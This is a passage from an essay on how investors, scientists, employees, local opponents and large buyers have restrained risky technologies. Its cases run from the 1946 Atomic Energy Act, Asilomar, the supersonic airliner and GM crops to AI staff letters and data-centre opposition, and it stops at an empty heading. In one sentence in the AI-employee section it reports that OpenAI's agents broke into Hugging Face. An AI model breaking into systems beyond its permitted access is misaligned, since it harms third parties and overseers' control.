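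The big funds proved less reliable when acting became risky for them. Hundreds of investors had joined Climate Action 100+, which pressed large polluters to cut their emissions. In February 2024 the fund management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left the group, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. Later that year Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit made it riskier for funds to press a whole industry to produce less, as the argument for diversified owners often requires them to do.

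Investors have even less power over the leading AI companies. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that give them most of the votes, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Other shareholders can try to persuade these people or sell their shares. An index fund can't credibly threaten to sell, because it has to hold whatever is in its index.

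## Scientists and employees

Scientists and engineers usually learn about a danger first, often years before insurers have any accidents to study. Outsiders tend to believe them, especially when they warn against work that pays them. They can also threaten to leave, which an index fund that owns the company's shares cannot do. If their skills are rare, the project may stop without them.

Employees can rarely stop an unsafe product by refusing to work on it alone. Suppose a company employs 800 engineers and could quickly replace 20 of them. If one engineer refuses, she loses her job and the company sells the product anyway. If 400 refuse together, the company probably has to give way, and all of them keep their jobs. Each might join if she knew that hundreds of others would, but nobody wants to go first. An open letter helps because everyone can see how many people have signed.

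But insiders also have reasons not to push for caution. Scientists depend on grants, often from the agency they would have to criticise, and most want to choose their experiments without asking an official. Employees of technology companies often hold much of their wealth in company shares. If one of the 800 engineers owns $5 million in shares, and a six-month delay for safety tests would cut their value by 20%, the delay would cost her $1 million, while nearly all the benefit would go to people she doesn't know.

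### The atomic scientists

After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. On 3 October, President Truman urged Congress to pass the War Department's proposal, the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a new commission sole control of fissionable materials, plants and technical information, and military officers could have held the commission's most powerful posts. Scientists who disclosed atomic information could have gone to prison for up to ten years according to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), or up to five according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

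The House Military Affairs Committee at first allowed only one day of hearings on the bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, spoke in favor. Leo Szilard and other physicists from the project hurried to Washington to object, and got the committee to hold a second day of hearings.

The Army had unintentionally prepared these scientists for politics by bringing them together at a few large sites, where they got to know each other and came to resent its secrecy rules. By the end of October, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. Time's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a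 showdown.

The Federation of Atomic Scientists had one small office and one secretary, and *Federation of American Scientists*, an encyclopedia article, puts the whole movement at roughly 3,000 people. But the scientists had built the bomb, and few Americans had ever seen scientists campaign for anything, so people listened. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions supported them.

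Some of the most famous physicists found the bill acceptable, including Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had been director and many scientists were loyal to him.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. The scientists don't deserve all the credit, because John Snyder, one of Truman's senior officials, had also criticised the bill for neglecting peaceful research. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

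The Act gave the scientists the civilian control they wanted. A new commission of five civilians took over the production of fissionable material and weapons and ran national laboratories for research. The armed forces gained a liaison committee, and the president could order the commission to give them weapons. International control failed as the Cold War began.

The scientists had the least success on secrecy. McMahon's first draft promised freer exchange of research, but a spying scandal in February 1946 alarmed Congress. The final Act kept most information about atomic weapons and fissionable materials secret unless the commission released it, and it allowed the death penalty for disclosing such secrets in order to injure the United States. The National WWII Museum nevertheless counts freer exchange of research among the scientists' gains.

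The campaign also served the scientists' own interests. Szilard told the House committee that the May-Johnson bill would keep young people out of the field, and physicists who could not publish would have had poor careers. In Yandle's terms, the same people were both Baptists and bootleggers. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it helps explain why they fought harder over who would control research than over how to run a reactor safely. The commission they won went on to put the growth of nuclear power ahead of safety research.

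### A pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Mertz described her plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz dropped the project and Berg postponed the experiment. No regulator could have stepped in that early, because the experiment was still only a student's plan.

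Mertz lost out because of her caution. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog genes in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes this as the kind of experiment that safety concerns had kept Mertz from doing. Cohen and Boyer later got the patents on the basic method.

By then a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different species. Biologists call the result recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have spliced in genes from animal viruses. Some of those who signed the request gave up their own experiments, although the technique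 had not harmed anyone.

About 150 molecular biologists, 90 of them American, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts the meeting day by day. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, a few months after it. Working groups sorted experiments by their likely danger and proposed precautions to match. These included secure laboratories and "biological containment", the use of weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory.

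On the third evening a law professor explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for harm, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their research. Fredrickson thinks these warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote at lunchtime. About four people voted against it, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the request for a pause.

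The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in mid-1976. A university laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding, but private companies did not have to follow them.

### The campaign against a federal law

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the research at Harvard and MIT for seven months, and other cities and states considered rules of their own. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the work. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Time's *DOOMSDAY* noted that a federal law would probably cover industry laboratories too.

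Many scientists who had called for caution now lobbied against the bill. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported an "intensive effort" to remove its strictest provisions. Watson campaigned against any law and regretted having supported the pause, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that the pause had been right at the time, but that he did not know whether he would do it again (Distillations).

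Harvard hired a registered lobbyist and helped form a group of universities called "Friends of DNA". Chira's *Playing to Win* explains that Harvard also drafted its own bill, which set federal safety rules and pre-empted local ones. Congressional staff said that the bill introduced in the House closely resembled it. Harvard had a good reason to want pre-emption, since many of its professors felt that the delay in Cambridge had let scientists elsewhere make important discoveries first, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

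Some lobbyists cared about commercial secrets. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (August 1977), Fornell wrote that he would prefer the federal health department to Kennedy's commission because he thought the department would properly handle "the proprietary aspects of our programs."

Scientists won a clear victory in New York, where Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive bill after the biologist Norton Zinder and others lobbied him. In Washington, Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, and no federal law followed, but the effect of the lobbying there is less clear. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) attributes the legislation's failure in committee partly to a feud between two House chairmen.

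The evidence had also changed by 1977, when specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. A scientist who supported the pause in 1974 and opposed Kennedy's bill three years later could therefore have been consistent. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978.

### Restraint or self-protection?

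Many people see Asilomar as a model of responsible science. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee for this research, defends it in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that nobody could reliably estimate the danger in 1975, so caution was sensible even though the feared disasters never happened. He thinks the whole system delayed research by two or three years at most. Scientists also accepted rules that slowed their work and cost them money, which people who cared only about their own freedom would probably not have proposed.

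Critics think the scientists acted early to stay in charge. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, ruled out discussion of genetic engineering in humans and of military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The group also pointed out in *Dealing With Experts* that the NIH funded most of the research whose safety it now oversaw. The Atomic Energy Commission had lost its regulatory role over a similar conflict of interest a few years before.

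Scientists and universities also had financial interests in the research. Stanford applied for the gene-splicing patent in November 1974, during the pause that Cohen and Boyer had both requested. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Cohen said that he would not profit personally from the patent, and that Stanford would use it to make companies follow the NIH guidelines.

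Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled anything. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes with a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones for some weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that young scientists thought it "almost chic" not to know the rules.

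The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest, since the same scientists could fear an epidemic and dislike inspectors. They restrained themselves most readily while they could choose the limits, and Asilomar produced real precautions sooner than any legislature could have. But a voluntary system depends on scientists continuing to want it. Walters notes that by 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to replace the remaining mandatory guidelines with a voluntary code. They turned out to be right about the danger, but had they been wrong, the government would have had no law to stop a private company.

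### AI employees for and against their employers

Employees of AI companies have organised over safety or military work several times since 2018. The table compares the four best-known cases.

| Case | Who took part | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Maven** (2018) | About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter, and about a dozen resigned | An end to Google's work on software that analysed military drone footage | Google let the contract expire |
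| **OpenAI's board** (November 2023) | More than 700 of about 770 employees, with support from investors | The return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board had fired | Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board |
| **"Right to warn"** (June 2024) | 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind | Freedom to report dangers without retaliation | California passed limited protections in 2025 |
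| **"Pacing the Frontier"** (July 2026) | 1,134 employees of several companies at first, and 1,324 within a week | Government help to develop ways of slowing AI development | OpenAI supported the aim, but the president still opposed slowing down in November |

Only about 5% of the staff at Google's parent company signed the Maven letter, but Google decided not to renew the contract. Its machine-learning engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, so Google had reason to keep them happy. Doing so cost little, because the contract was initially worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of the parent company's annual revenue, although managers hoped it would lead to much more. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

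The victory did not stop the project, because other contractors took over the work. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that it and Amazon had with the Israeli government. By then the industry had laid off many people, so employees had less power, and the contract was much larger, so Google had more to lose. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025.

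OpenAI's employees had far more power in 2023, and they used it against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. The board fired Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Nearly all the employees then threatened to quit, which would have left the board overseeing a company with almost no staff.

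Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. An engineer with $5 million in shares could have lost most of that sum if the company broke up. Money was probably not the only reason for signing the letter, though. Many employees trusted Altman more than directors they hardly knew, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. A law firm that reviewed the events later concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Few employees can therefore have seen the letter as a vote against safety, but the outcome showed that a board could hardly overrule the staff and the main investor together.

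In both cases employees could credibly threaten to leave. Google's employees could get what they wanted without hurting the main business, while OpenAI's employees thought they were saving the company. Employees seem most likely to restrain their employer when the dangerous work is a small part of its business and they can easily find other jobs. They are more likely to defend their employer when outsiders or a board they don't trust threaten the company.

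### The right to warn

The 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter relied on their knowledge and credibility, since they could not threaten to shut anything down. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Six of them signed anonymously.

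Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the practice, OpenAI ended it and said it would not take back anyone's earned shares.

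Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI company can often take a serious risk without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It bars developers of frontier AI from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also let staff report such dangers anonymously and tell them what happens after they report.

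SB 53 gives less protection than the signatories asked for. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not be protected. The signatories also wanted protection for people who go public after other channels have failed, which the law does not provide. But companies have a fair reason to resist a general right to publish, because a warning about a model can reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model.

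### Pacing the Frontier

In early 2026, after Anthropic had refused the government's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. They accused officials of playing the companies off against each other and said, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The 800 engineers in the earlier example also didn't know where the others stood, even though they all worked at one company.

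On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

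*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called for companies and countries to slow the race together, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government did.

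Some company leaders also signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a response quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

Executives could support the request because it would not put their company behind its rivals. If the engineer's employer pauses alone for six months, her $5 million in shares loses 20% of its value, or $1 million. If every competitor pauses too, the shares might lose only 4%, or $200,000. She may therefore sincerely want a slowdown for everyone and still oppose one at her company alone.

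Companies also need the government's help because an agreement among rivals to slow development could be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output. Existing exemptions from competition law protect these agreements only in part.

TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that some sceptics of AI catastrophe still worry about regulatory capture. A joint slowdown could protect the leading AI developers if it stopped others from catching up, but the statement proposes no rule, so nobody can yet tell whether it would have that effect. The atomic scientists had a specific bill to defeat, and the biologists at Asilomar wrote rules for their own laboratories. The AI employees asked someone else to design the restraint, which made their statement easier to sign but also let the government ignore it more easily.

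The statement had produced little government action by November 2026. In September the heads of several companies made their own pledges, but President Trump kept the existing voluntary arrangement, in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. The signatories can't claim much credit for that arrangement, since they had described government work to monitor new models as already under way.

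In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger AI rules, considers what the newly elected Congress might do. Trump strongly opposes pacing, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that many votes for a strong law, but that whistleblower protection for AI staff might get them from the two parties together.

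## Public opposition, local permits and large buyers

Most people who worry about a technology don't work on it, so they can't threaten to resign. They usually form one of Olson's large, latent groups. They gain power mainly when a project needs something that others can refuse, such as money from a legislature, a building permit from a town or orders from a supermarket chain. Political scientists call this a veto point, and a campaign that targets one has to persuade only a few people.

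A veto point can also change who organises. Suppose a new plant would save three million customers $10 each, or $30 million in all, but its noise would cut the value of 400 nearby homes by $20,000 each, or $8 million. Few people would care about it in a national vote. But if the permit depends on five town councillors, each of the 400 households has enough at stake to come to the meeting. Three councillors can then stop a plant that would leave the country $22 million better off. The company could probably prevent this by compensating the households.

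### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the government would help build a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France had agreed to build one, Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six. American officials and manufacturers feared losing the market. Yet the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel in their book *Advice and Dissent* (1974).

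Kennedy asked manufacturers to pay a quarter of the cost of developing a supersonic transport. Within two weeks, four of them said they probably couldn't take part on those terms, according to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976). The government later raised its share to 90%.

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, or sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. To find out how much of this noise people would accept, the government flew military jets over several cities. In the largest test, in 1964, jets produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, counts 1,254 flights, 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

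At the end of the test, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength, which averaged 1.3 pounds of pressure per square foot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme, remained optimistic. But if a route crossed five million people, the other 27% would come to 1.35 million. The airliner's booms would also have been stronger than those in the test. Kennedy's proposal had set a limit of 1.5 pounds for cruising. In 1968 Boeing gave up its original design, whose movable wings were too heavy, and the aircraft grew to more than twice the weight Kennedy had planned. Its expected boom rose to 2 pounds while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating.

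### From nine members to a vote in Congress

In March 1967 two Harvard scientists, the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. It started with nine members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*, and grew to about 4,000. Shurcliff spent most of his evenings and weekends on it for four years. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers and drew "bang zone" maps of the areas that would hear regular booms. When he and a few other opponents paid $7,000 for newspaper advertisements, one reader anonymously donated $10,000.

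Olson's theory would not predict Shurcliff's campaign against the supersonic airliner, since he gained no more from quiet skies than his neighbours did. He was the kind of entrepreneur Wilson described, and he kept the cost of organising very low by doing much of the work himself. But he could not stop the project without Congress, which had to approve its funding every year.

Congress easily approved money for Boeing's supersonic airliner throughout the 1960s. Boeing was based in Washington State, whose two senators chaired committees whose help other senators needed for their own projects. In 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 against an attempt by William Proxmire of Wisconsin to cut off the money. President Nixon received two largely unfavourable expert reviews that year but decided to go ahead, and his administration kept the harsher review secret until August 1971.

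In 1970 the administration asked for $290 million for the supersonic transport (SST), about $1.40 for each American, a sum few taxpayers would have written to Congress about. But the Vietnam War had strained the budget, an election was due, and the first Earth Day that April had brought environmental campaigners wide attention. Laurence Moss, a young engineer, used a wealthy schoolteacher's donation to unite opponents in the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition and two Senate aides persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the project. The economists ranged from Milton Friedman, who wanted much less government, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who wanted more.

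The Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the money each state could expect from subcontracts. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, then drew a map for the coalition showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. This let members of Congress see a cost that was spread thinly among taxpayers.

Some environmental arguments were weaker. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led the secret review, testified that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He was right about the sound energy, but people would not have heard it as fifty times louder. Other scientists warned that exhaust from a large fleet could damage the ozone layer, and one predicted 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Supporters replied that nobody knew this would happen, and that the two prototypes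 Congress was paying for could not cause such harm.

On 3 December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the American supersonic transport (SST). A compromise kept the project going until the end of March 1971. Members of the House had often been able to vote on such funding amendments without being recorded, but a reform had just ended that. In a separate vote on 18 March, the House cut off the funding by 217 to 203 in Bell's count. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) and American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* give slightly different totals. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funding, and in May it defeated the House's last attempt to revive the project. The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the project, and no American SST had flown.

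### Booms or budgets?

The opponents formed a blocking coalition, an alliance that agrees only on stopping a proposal, not on what should replace it. Historians disagree about whether objections to the noise or to the spending mattered more. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a study based on archives and interviews with activists, credits the public's dislike of sonic booms. Primack and von Hippel admired the scientists in the campaign but think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

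Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress in 1974. Those who had switched from support to opposition mostly cited the cost or other priorities, and only a minority cited the environment. Supporters of the aircraft often blamed environmentalists for its defeat. Bell concluded that neither argument would have been enough alone. Politicians explaining their votes three years later may not be reliable, but his conclusion is consistent with the broad majority.

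The two causes also overlapped, because some of the poor economics resulted from the campaign against the sonic boom. An SST that could not fly supersonically over land had fewer routes and so fewer likely buyers. Senator Hugh Scott told Bell that the economics got worse once the government had made concessions to environmental complaints.

The aircraft would probably have failed commercially even without a campaign against it. In 1971 its supporters looked for private money to continue the project, but Bugos reports that airlines, manufacturers and banks showed too little interest. Pan American and TWA dropped Concorde in 1973. Pan American had calculated that Concorde used two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, according to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*.

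But governments can keep an unprofitable project going for a long time. An editor at The Economist told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde programme years earlier if it had looked only at the costs. A treaty with France, the embarrassment of withdrawing and 60,000 jobs kept Britain in. Garwin's panel thought bringing the American aircraft into production could cost $3 billion to $5 billion more than building the prototypes. Without the campaign, taxpayers might well have paid much of that before the airlines refused to buy.

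### Modified crops in Europe

Many British shoppers willingly bought genetically modified food at first. In 1996 the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway started selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. That autumn, soya beans that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller began to arrive in Europe. American exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, and soya went into a large share of processed food, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified beans.

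Earlier that year the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with modified crops, but it made people distrust officials who said the crops were safe. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later found the work too flawed to support that conclusion. By then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food".

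Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer followed in March 1999, and Tesco, the country's largest chain, in April. Sainsbury's also joined Carrefour in France and several other European chains to find suppliers of unmodified ingredients. Within weeks of Sainsbury's decision, the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé gave up modified ingredients.

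A small share of shoppers can cause this. Suppose a chain sells $20 billion of food a year and keeps 20 cents of each dollar after paying its suppliers, and that avoiding modified soya would cost it $10 million a year. If 1% of its customers went elsewhere, it would lose $200 million in sales and $40 million in profit. It should therefore switch if it otherwise expects to lose more than one customer in 400. While every chain sells modified food, those customers have nowhere to go. After the first chain withdraws it, the others risk losing them.

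In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro attribute much of the campaign's success to the structure of the food business. A few chains dominated British grocery sales, and they competed partly on the reputation of their own brands. Campaigners could therefore threaten those reputations by targeting a handful of companies, which could give orders to hundreds of suppliers. Monsanto was not exposed to European shoppers in this way because it sold seeds to farmers.

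European governments could also block new modified crops, because they voted together on each one. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The EU approved no new modified crop between 1998 and May 2004, when it allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. By then the new rules required a label on food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient came from modified crops. After a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay", but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

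### Why the campaign achieved less in America

In 1992 American regulators decided that most genetically modified foods needed neither special approval nor a label. Shoppers therefore could not tell which products to avoid, and supermarkets gained little by removing them. By 1999 farmers had planted modified seed on about half of the country's soya fields, so they stood to lose from any restriction.

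In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), the political scientist Thomas Bernauer stresses divisions within the industry. European food companies and retailers broke with the biotechnology firms once consumers objected, while American farmers, food companies and biotechnology firms largely stayed together. Europe's decision-making also favoured strict rules, since a few determined governments could hold up an approval for everyone. Schurman and Munro emphasise the campaigners and companies' views of their own interests more, but both accounts depend on what the large buyers did.

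Pressure from large buyers led Monsanto to drop two genetically modified crops in the United States. It withdrew a beetle-resistant potato in 2001 after McDonald's and makers of frozen chips told growers they did not want it. In 2004 it shelved a modified wheat after buyers in Europe and Japan warned that they might stop buying American wheat. In both cases a few customers bought a large part of the crop and could refuse it, whatever regulators decided.

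### Stopping a product nobody has shown to be dangerous

Many scientists think the campaign against genetically modified crops did more harm than good. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined the results of 147 studies and estimated that modified crops had cut chemical pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%. Europe's caution may also have harmed poor countries. Zambia refused genetically modified American maize during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe.

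Campaigners had some grounds for opposing genetically modified crops. Nobody had much long-term evidence in 1998, and the first modified crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a tiny risk. Wildlife was also a concern. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds, and fewer of the insects that live on them, in modified beet and oilseed rape than in ordinary crops, because farmers killed more of the weeds. Modified maize did better than ordinary maize. The harm to wildlife was a reason to regulate particular crops and weedkillers, but a poor reason to refuse every new crop for almost six years.

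A supermarket loses the same sale whether a customer fears a real danger or an imaginary one, so it does not have to decide whether the fear is justified. Large buyers can therefore act much faster than regulators, but they are no better than their customers at telling a safe technology from a dangerous one.

### Nuclear power in France and the United States

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. France began a large reactor-building programme in 1974, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Both countries mainly used water-cooled reactors of similar design, and both had strong protest movements. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched against a French reactor at Creys-Malville, and one protester died in clashes with the police.

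The effect of opposition to nuclear plants depended heavily on how many institutions could block a plant. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in the United States, France, Sweden and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). American opponents could challenge a plant at licensing hearings, in the courts and through state governments. In France, one state-owned utility built the plants with the support of a strong central government, and local inquiries could rarely stop it. French protesters had their main success in 1981, when a new president cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany.

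But American reactors had serious problems that protesters did not cause. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. High interest rates made long projects very expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as engineering and labour supervision, caused over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings from 1976 to 2017.

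Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that reactor construction costs rose far less in France than in the United States. All three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power. French engineers built the same few designs many times for a single customer, while American utilities ordered many different designs. That difference could explain much of the gap even if nobody had protested in either country.

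Delay and interest rates multiply each other, so no study can neatly separate their effects on cost. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion for a reactor at 5% interest, a two-year delay costs it $205 million. At 10%, the same delay costs $420 million. About half of the $420 million is due to the higher rate, but the utility would not have paid any of it without the delay.

Opposition played a clearer role in the closure of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. Its owner had finished it by the mid-1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion, so closing it could not save that money. But a reactor needed an evacuation plan, and in 1983 the county government concluded that no plan could get people off the crowded island in time. The state took over the plant and closed it before it had sold any power commercially. Most of the cancelled reactors were never finished, and falling demand and rising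 costs probably did more than protest to stop them.

Stopping a reactor also doesn't remove all danger, because something else has to supply the electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's later decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced them.

### The campaigns against data centres

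AI companies need data centers, which require land, electricity and permits, and this has given the public a veto point that it lacks over AI itself. Residents object mainly to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. One resident complained to local media that the developer does not pay for grid improvements and that the cost "goes to the people" (Fortune, 2026).

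Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

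Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI research firm, and sells its full report, so it gains from attention to the subject. Its figures combine blocked and delayed projects, but Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) describes them all as "successfully blocked". Data Center Watch's earlier report, which covered two years, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so delays made up 72% of the total.

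Opposition is also only one cause of delay. *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 may come late. Sightline attributes this to power shortages, permit problems and organised opposition from residents. As with American reactors, protests may add little delay to a project already held up for another reason, such as waiting for a grid connection.

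State politicians filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, or temporary bans, in a total of 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first statewide moratorium. A statewide ban matters more than a town's refusal because a company that is refused a permit in one place can often apply in the next county.

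### What the public thinks of AI

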